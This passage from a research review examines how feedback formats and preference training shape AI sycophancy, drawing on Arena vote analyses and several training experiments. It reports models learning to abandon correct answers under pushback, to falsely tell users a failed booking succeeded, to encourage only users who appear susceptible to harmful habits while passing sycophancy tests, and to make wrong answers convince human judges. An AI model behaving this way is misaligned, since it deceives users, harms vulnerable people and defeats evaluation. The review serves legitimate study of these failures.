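The absolute format is not solely to blame. A thumbs-up or thumbs-down rating does have a particular weakness, because the user sees one pleasant answer without a more candid one beside it. But OpenAI's A/B tests also use side-by-side preferences, and these evidently showed no problem serious enough to outweigh the other results, though OpenAI did not publish the results for each format. ChatGPT also occasionally shows ordinary users two answers and asks which they prefer. *Users as Annotators* (Cai and Li, 2025) proposes detecting careless users by how rarely they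 prefer the stronger of two models, but this would not detect an attentive user who enjoys flattery.

### Formatting and refusals in Arena

Arena's votes are the best-known pairwise record from users. A Bradley–Terry model turns them into a score for each chatbot.

Movva and colleagues found that answers with headings, lists or bold type won 19 percentage points more often in Arena than answers of the same length without them. Part of the reason may be that better models use more formatting. But in Community Alignment, where one model wrote all four answers, annotators disliked plain paragraphs even more. Most people seem to want the formatting itself, though an estimated 18% of Community Alignment's annotators preferred paragraphs. Formatting is a shortcut when it doesn't improve the answer, as with bold type on a wrong date, but a list does make a recipe easier to follow.

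The largest penalty, 31 points, was for refusing a request. Many of these refusals were correct, because the user had asked for something toxic and the other model had supplied it. Users who voted against correct refusals weren't being careless, and they may well vote the same way again. Their votes reflect what they wanted, which in these cases isn't what a developer should train a model to do.

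Arena's remedy for the effects of length and formatting is called style control. It adds the difference in style between the two answers to the Bradley–Terry formula:

P(A beats B) = σ(w_A − w_B + c × (style_A − style_B))

Here w is a model's score, style stands for measures such as length and the number of headings, and c is the weight that voters give to those measures. The software estimates c from all the votes. Suppose one chatbot beats another 55% of the time, a lead of 0.2, and its longer answers account for all of that lead. With style control, the two chatbots have equal scores.

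Style control has the same problem as the experiment with lawyers. If the better chatbot writes longer answers because it covers more of the question, the correction removes credit it deserved. Correcting for length and formatting also doesn't adjust for confidence or flattery, which are harder to count.

### Twenty-seven private entries

Companies can also exploit the leaderboard directly. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that Arena let a few companies test many versions of a model privately and publish only the best score. Meta tested 27 versions in the month before it released Llama 4. The Llama 4 Maverick on the leaderboard was an experimental version tuned for conversation, not the model Meta released to the public. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which competes with these companies and had its own models on the site.

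Picking the best of many scores raises the result even if all the versions are identical, because each score is partly luck. Singh and colleagues tested this by entering the same model twice under different names. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. Each score had a margin of error of about 20 points, so the best of 27 identical copies would score about 20 points above their average.

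Versions that really differ offer more to gain. Two versions of a larger Cohere model, both candidates for release, scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them. A 38-point lead means winning about 55% of votes against the weaker version, so a slight advantage with voters can raise a model many places. Some of the 38-point difference may be luck. The paper's simulations are a less reliable guide to the size of the effect, since one passage gives a gain of about 100 points for 10 versions and another gives about 50 points for 20.

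This kind of selection would work just as well on a leaderboard of star ratings, but the pairwise format influences which versions win. If headings and lists attract votes, a company that enters 27 versions and keeps the favorite is likely to keep one that uses plenty of both, even if nobody there intended it.

A company can also train on Arena's data. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all the site's data, while 83 models with downloadable weights shared less than a third. When they increased Arena's share of a small model's training mixture from zero to 70%, the model's win rate on Arena Hard, a test that closely tracks the leaderboard, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, but it improved little on other tasks. Part of the improvement may be real skill at the kinds of questions Arena's visitors ask, but a buyer with different questions would not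 benefit much.

By 2026, researchers were also trying to correct the votes. Movva and colleagues reversed the votes in which visitors had most clearly preferred unsafe content to a refusal, then recalculated the ranking. Of 30 models, 16 moved by at least 50 points. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 112, which put it ahead of Gemini 1.5 Pro, and Llama 4 Maverick fell five places. Movva and colleagues also trained a small reward model on Arena's data with up to 1,000 of these votes reversed. Its accuracy on a safety test, where guessing would score 25%, rose from 8.9% to 46.2%, with no clear loss on other tests. Both corrections kept the pairwise format but required someone to decide which votes were wrong.

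## Training experiments: does the format change what the model learns?

Votes and ratings show what people preferred, but not what a model would learn from them. To find that out, researchers train models and compare their behavior before and after. Several recent experiments use open models whose developers released a copy after each stage of training, so outsiders can see when a behavior appears and repeat a stage with different data.

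### Training on pairs and on single labels

Most of these experiments do without a separate reward model. In direct preference optimization (DPO), the assistant's own probabilities take its place. As explained earlier, ideal training multiplies the starting probability of each answer by e^(βr) and rescales. Working backwards from a change in probability gives the reward it implies:

implied reward = (1/β) × ln(new probability / starting probability) + a constant for the prompt

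DPO puts these implied rewards into the usual pairwise loss, where the constant cancels:

DPO loss = −log σ(implied reward of chosen − implied reward of rejected)

Suppose β is 1 and training doubles the probability of the plain answer about the Eiffel Tower and halves that of the flattering one. The loss then falls from 0.69 to 0.22. It would fall just as far if training quadrupled the first probability and left the second unchanged, because the loss depends only on the ratio of the two.

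DPO needs two answers to the same prompt. Kahneman–Tversky optimization (KTO) needs only one answer, marked good or bad, so it suits thumbs up and down. It compares the implied reward with a reference point z, which depends on how far the assistant has drifted from the starting model on average. Leaving out weights, the loss is

for a good answer: 1 − σ(implied reward − z)

for a bad answer: 1 − σ(z − implied reward)

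The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky described how people judge gains and losses against a reference point, hence the name.

### Sycophancy from neutral pairs

Blank, Ying and colleagues traced sycophancy through the training of OLMo 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026). They asked the model 1,000 factual multiple-choice questions that it could answer correctly, then objected to each answer in 11 ways, such as "Are you sure?" or "That's wrong! Try again." None of the objections named another answer. The sycophancy rate is the share of correct answers that the model changed to wrong ones.

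This rate was 12.5% after the imitation stage (supervised fine-tuning), 31.6% after DPO and 33.0% in the finished model.

The preference data seem unlikely to have caused the rise in sycophancy. Of roughly 260,000 pairs, the team found only 11 in which a user corrected a fact, and none showed the model giving in. When an AI judge found that just one answer in a pair endorsed a false premise, that answer was the chosen one only 10.6% of the time. The labels therefore discouraged agreement with false claims, at least where the judge detected it. Shapira and colleagues' theory, in which sycophancy grows because the reward favors agreement, doesn't easily explain the rise.

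Blank and colleagues think the trained model learned from the difference between the two models that wrote the answers. In nearly half the pairs, the developers took the chosen answer from a large Qwen3 model and the rejected one from a very small Qwen3 model, without having a judge compare them. The large model gave in to 13.6% of objections and the small one to 0.6%. When one model writes all the chosen answers and the other all the rejected ones, the reward that best explains the labels is the logarithm of an answer's probability under the first model divided by its probability under the second. For giving in, that is about ln(13.6 / 0.6), or 3.1. DPO then pushes the trained model toward whatever the large model does more often than the small one, even if the pairs contain no example of it.

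To test this, the team trained 15 students on answers from different pairs of writers. The log-ratio of the writers' sycophancy rates explained 76% of the variation in the students' rates. With the original two writers, the student's rate reached 38%, nearly three times that of the large model it had learned from. When the labels were swapped to prefer the worse writer, the rate fell to 0.6%. But swapping the labels is not a remedy, since it also cut the student's accuracy on a standard knowledge test from 58% to 39%, partly because its answers ran past the length limit.

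The team filtered out up to 60,000 suspicious pairs with a method that had worked on another unwanted behavior, but sycophancy hardly changed. Training on 75,000 pairs drawn at random from the two-writer half was enough to bring the sycophancy rate to 31%.

### The pair or the contrast?

Blank and colleagues then trained the same starting model on the same answers with other methods:

| Training method | Input | Sycophancy rate |
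| --- | --- | --- |
| No preference training | None | 12.5% |
| Imitation | Chosen answers only | 21.3% |
| DPO | Pairs | 31.6% |
| APO-Zero | Pairs | 32.4% |
| KTO | Single answers marked good or bad | 33.6% |
| SimPO | Pairs | 39.2% |
| IPO | Pairs | 42.4% |
| ORPO | Pairs | 44.1% |
| APO-Down | Pairs | 44.5% |

Training a model only to imitate the chosen answers produced less than half the rise that DPO did, while all six alternatives that also used the rejected answers matched or exceeded DPO's rise. The figures for IPO and APO-Down are unreliable because the models trained with them gave no readable answer to 27% and 49% of the objections, respectively.

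KTO never compares two answers to the same prompt, yet it raised sycophancy as much as DPO did, so the cause seems to be the contrast between good and bad answers, whether or not they come in pairs. If a company's thumbs-up answers came mostly from one model and its thumbs-down answers from another, training on those ratings could have the same effect.

But this experiment changed only the training method. To get data for KTO, the team split each pair and marked the chosen answer good and the rejected one bad. Nobody rated an answer on its own, so we can't tell whether people giving absolute ratings would have favored the same answers. The imitation run also used five times DPO's learning rate, which makes that comparison less exact.

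Changing which models wrote the answers made a large difference even when the training method stayed the same. Tülu 3, an open model from the same institute, was also trained with DPO, but an AI judge picked the chosen and rejected answers from a pool of models. In Blank and colleagues' test, Tülu 3's sycophancy rate fell from 11.4% to 7.0% during DPO. When they kept its prompts but took the answers from the two Qwen3 models, the rate rose to 27.0%. They recommend taking answers from models with similar levels of sycophancy, for instance by letting a judge choose from a large pool.

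### Sycophancy before preference training

Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, reached a different conclusion using three open model families and three tests. In the rebuttal test, a user disputes a correct mathematical or medical answer and proposes a wrong one. In the opinion test, users describe themselves and their views before asking which side the model takes. In the social test, people ask for advice, and an AI judge checks whether the model validates them, avoids direct guidance or accepts their framing of the problem.

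| Test | Model | Before imitation | After imitation | After preference training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rebuttal | SmolLM3 | 65.9% | 53.4% | 48.0% |
| Rebuttal | OLMo 3 | 78.4% | 60.5% | 63.8% |
| Rebuttal | Tülu 3 | 59.0% | 50.9% | 45.1% |
| Opinion | SmolLM3 | 71.4% | 91.8% | 91.8% |
| Opinion | OLMo 3 | 71.6% | 79.6% | 81.8% |
| Opinion | Tülu 3 | 72.1% | 84.8% | 92.0% |
| Social | SmolLM3 | 41.2% | 76.6% | 74.2% |
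| Social | OLMo 3 | 52.9% | 83.9% | 87.9% |
| Social | Tülu 3 | 47.5% | 74.5% | 73.7% |

Preference training raised the score in four of the nine cases, by 4.2 points on average. Across all nine cases, the average change was only about 0.3 points. In every case, the score after the imitation stage was at least 92% of the score after preference training.

The 92% figure slightly overstates the contribution of the earlier stages. It is Tülu 3's opinion score after the imitation stage (84.8%) divided by its later score (92.0%). But a model that ignored the user's views would score about 50% on that test, and the imitation stage accounts for 83% of the later score's margin above 50%. The social scores are also averages, which can hide larger changes. For example, preference training made OLMo 3 more likely to validate people whom an online community had judged to be in the wrong, with the rate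 rising from 74.0% to 87.6%.

Even so, most of the increase in the social scores came from the imitation stage. One likely reason is that the models saw 7 to 43 times as many examples in that stage as in preference training. Yang and colleagues also found a pattern of activity inside each model that accompanies agreement with users, and measured how strongly each dataset activated it. For every model, the four datasets that activated it most strongly came from the imitation stage.

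This doesn't rule out human preferences as a partial cause. Leading AI models that had already been through preference training wrote a sizable part of the imitation data, so some of the sycophancy may have come from human judgments of an earlier model. Judgments of answers also aren't the only source of increases. OLMo 3's opinion score rose by a further 11.7 points in its last stage, where the reward comes from programs that check whether an answer is right.

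### How firmly a model held its answer

A third study questions the usual measure. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, point out that counting changed answers mixes the user's influence with how firmly the model held its answer. They measure the two separately:

lead = ln(probability of the model's answer / probability of the suggested answer)

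push = lead before the suggestion − lead after it

Suppose one model gives 1889 a probability of 50% and 1887 a probability of 30%, so 1889 leads by 0.5 in natural log probability. A second model gives them 95% and 1%, a lead of 4.6. When a user suggests 1887, the lead falls by 1 in the first model and by 3 in the second. Only the first model changes its answer, so it looks more sycophantic, although the suggestion moved the second model three times as far.

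Post-training made leads roughly 2 to 20 times larger, so Yao and colleagues compared models on answers with equal leads, using 13 versions from five families of open models. They found two behaviors with different origins.

Before any imitation or preference training, models deferred to claims that appeared in the same message as the question. They gave more weight to a professor than to a stranger who is usually wrong, and later training mostly kept that order. In 196 of 200 comparisons between two suggestions, the one that influenced the first version of a model more also influenced the final version more.

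The models' tendency to abandon their answers when a user objected mostly appeared later in training. When the user replied "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", the early versions largely kept their answers. The final versions abandoned more than half of their low-confidence correct answers and between 6% and 52% of their highest-confidence ones. When the user's reply named another answer, models that had been through later training switched to it 61–100% of the time. They adopted the same suggestion only 12–52% of the time when it came with the question.

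### What the three studies have in common

The type of objection explains part of the disagreement. Every rebuttal in Yang and colleagues' factual test named a wrong answer, while none did in Blank and colleagues' main test. When Blank and colleagues did name one, OLMo 3 gave way 97.5% of the time before DPO and 96.7% after it. The rate was already so high before DPO that it couldn't have risen much. Yang and colleagues' test left room for a larger rise, but they found one of only 3.3 points. Preference training therefore seems to have made OLMo 3 much more likely to give way when the objection named no answer, but to have changed little when it named a wrong one.

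All three studies found that DPO made Tülu 3 less likely to abandon a correct answer and OLMo models more likely to, though Yao and colleagues tested OLMo 2 instead of OLMo 3. Their result holds for equally firm answers, so greater confidence doesn't fully explain Tülu 3's improvement.

Tülu 3 and the OLMo models were all trained with DPO on pairwise data, yet their sycophancy changed in opposite directions, so the format alone doesn't determine the outcome. Blank and colleagues' explanation is that it matters which models write the answers. This fits both results, but they couldn't fully check it on Tülu 3 because its developers don't specify which model wrote each answer.

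The remaining dispute is partly about which behavior counts. The imitation stage seems to establish much of a model's tendency to validate users and agree with their opinions, which Blank and colleagues didn't test. Preference data can add a strong tendency to abandon a correct answer when a user objects without giving a reason. All the evidence on the preference stage comes from models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, so larger models may differ.

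### Thumbs from susceptible users

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) studied what happens when some users reward sycophancy, which nobody set out to do in the OLMo 3 data. They had other language models play users who talked to Llama 3 8B and scored its replies. They treated the highest-scoring sixteenth of conversations as thumbs up and the lowest-scoring sixteenth as thumbs down, trained Llama on them with KTO, and repeated the process.

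In one setting, users asked the model to book a ticket, but the booking tool returned an error they couldn't see. Users disliked hearing about errors, and the model learned to tell them that the booking had succeeded. In another setting, users described a problem such as gambling or drinking and rewarded encouragement, so the model learned to encourage them.

The researchers then made only 2% of the users in the second setting reward encouragement. Each user had a short profile suggesting they were either easily influenced or independent. The model learned to encourage the susceptible users and give everyone else appropriate advice. It did this even when the profile didn't explicitly call the user gullible.

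A small minority of susceptible users is enough to teach the model to encourage them instead of giving sound advice, because it can treat them differently from everyone else. Suppose encouragement earns 1 point from a susceptible user and loses 1 point with anyone else, while sound advice always earns 0. Encouraging everyone would lower the average reward by 0.96, but encouraging only the susceptible 2% would raise it by 0.02. Such a model can also pass standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity. With 2% of users susceptible, its scores were no different from the original model's.

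Two defenses worked poorly. Mixing in existing safety data didn't help much, even when it made up 75% of the training examples. Having GPT-4o mini remove harmful conversations worked better but sometimes led to subtler manipulation. In the booking task, the model stopped lying about the error and instead tried to talk users out of the trip.

This result doesn't depend on thumbs ratings. Training only on the best-rated conversations produced similar behavior, though more slowly and less reliably. The contrast with bad answers sped up learning, but the users' tastes were enough to teach the behavior. The same users would probably have preferred encouragement when choosing between two replies, too. The format may matter less than whether the model can tell who will judge it, since a conversation may reveal a lot about a user but usually reveals nothing about a paid annotator.

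The experiment used simulated users, and the researchers designed the susceptible ones to reward harmful replies. Later evidence supports parts of the result. OpenAI's 2025 update to GPT-4o, which was trained partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from real users, made ChatGPT more flattering, though that case doesn't show that the model targeted susceptible users. In Bhattacharjee and colleagues' tests, giving models user profiles increased undue agreement even without further training.

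### Answers that convince human judges

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested trained models on real people. They trained a small Llama 2 model to answer questions about long passages and argue for its answers. One reward model learned from 8,525 verdicts on single answers to such questions, and another from 38,716 pairwise votes on Chatbot Arena. A third experiment used programming problems and rewarded programs for passing two simple tests, which imitated how people check code.

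Afterwards, 35 people had three minutes to judge each answer about a passage, and ten students had ten minutes for each program. The table shows how often they accepted wrong answers:

| Source of the reward | Before training | After training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Verdicts on single answers | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Pairwise votes | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Two simple program tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The models barely improved at the tasks but became better at making wrong answers look right. They invented more plausible statistics, argued more consistently for wrong answers, and wrote programs that were harder to read. One program passed all the tests a judge wrote for it but only 27% of the full set.

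Single verdicts and pairwise votes led to almost the same rise, 24.1 and 23.5 points, which suggests that neither format protects much against convincing errors. But different people judged different material in each format, so the comparison isn't clean. The people giving single verdicts had no time limit, so careful judging didn't prevent the problem either.

When Wen and colleagues rewarded only correct answers, the judges' acceptance of wrong ones rose much less, so the imperfect reward was a major cause of the rise. The final judges saw one answer at a time, and the team suggests testing whether more detailed feedback would help them. Rubrics are one form of detailed feedback, but Mahmoud and colleagues found a similar problem with them in a 2026 experiment, where a model trained with a weak judge earned credit for criteria it hadn't met.

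### Six kinds of feedback with matched noise

Ideally, an experiment would train the same learner on several formats and keep everything else equal. Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, came close to this, using simulated robots and cars. They chose ten tasks, such as running and merging into traffic, where the true reward is known. From it, they generated six kinds of feedback:

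- ratings of a short clip from 1 to 10
- comparisons of two clips
- demonstrations of good behavior
- corrections of a clip
- descriptions, which score a whole group of similar situations
- comparisons of two such groups

Researchers trained a reward model on each kind of feedback, then trained a new agent on each reward model. They also added errors of comparable size to every kind of feedback.

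Other kinds of feedback matched or beat comparisons on many tasks, and the two kinds based on groups of situations usually did best. As errors increased, reward models trained on ratings and comparisons diverged more from the true reward than those trained on descriptions. A description, like a rubric criterion, applies to many cases at once.

Part of that advantage may come from the setup, because a group's score is an average over many similar moments, while a rating covers one clip of up to 50 steps. Metz and colleagues also acknowledge that people may find it hard to describe such groups.

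Matching the errors also removes one of the main differences between the formats and may be unfair to comparisons, since people in Shah and colleagues' experiments made fewer mistakes when comparing than when rating. The simulated errors were random and did not consistently favor long, confident or flattering answers, so the experiment shows how noise affects each format but not how shortcuts do.

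### The missing experiment

None of these studies varies only the format of human feedback and measures the effect on sycophancy. Blank and colleagues changed the training method but kept the same labels. Bansal and colleagues compared reward models trained on ratings with ones trained on choices, but they used judgments from GPT-3.5 rather than people and didn't test for sycophancy.

The missing study would use one set of prompts and answers, including many prompts in which the user makes a false claim. One model would write all the answers, so differences between writers couldn't affect the result. The researchers would randomly assign people to choose between answers, rate them, rank them or write critiques, and give each group the same total time. They would then train copies of one starting model on each group's feedback.

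DPO takes pairs and KTO takes single labels, so if choices were trained with DPO and ratings with KTO, a difference in the results might come from the training method rather than the feedback format. One solution is to turn every group's verdicts into pairs and use DPO throughout. This would discard the absolute level of the ratings, so a second set of runs could use the method best suited to each format.

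The tests after training should include both bare objections and objections that name an alternative answer, with the model's original answers matched for how firmly it held them. The user should be right in some of the tests, because a format that makes a model ignore every objection would lower its sycophancy score but also make it reject valid corrections.

The differences between formats may be small. By a standard calculation, distinguishing a sycophancy rate of 37% from one of 40% takes about 4,000 test messages per model. Two copies of a model trained on identical feedback can also differ by chance, so researchers would have to train several copies for each format.
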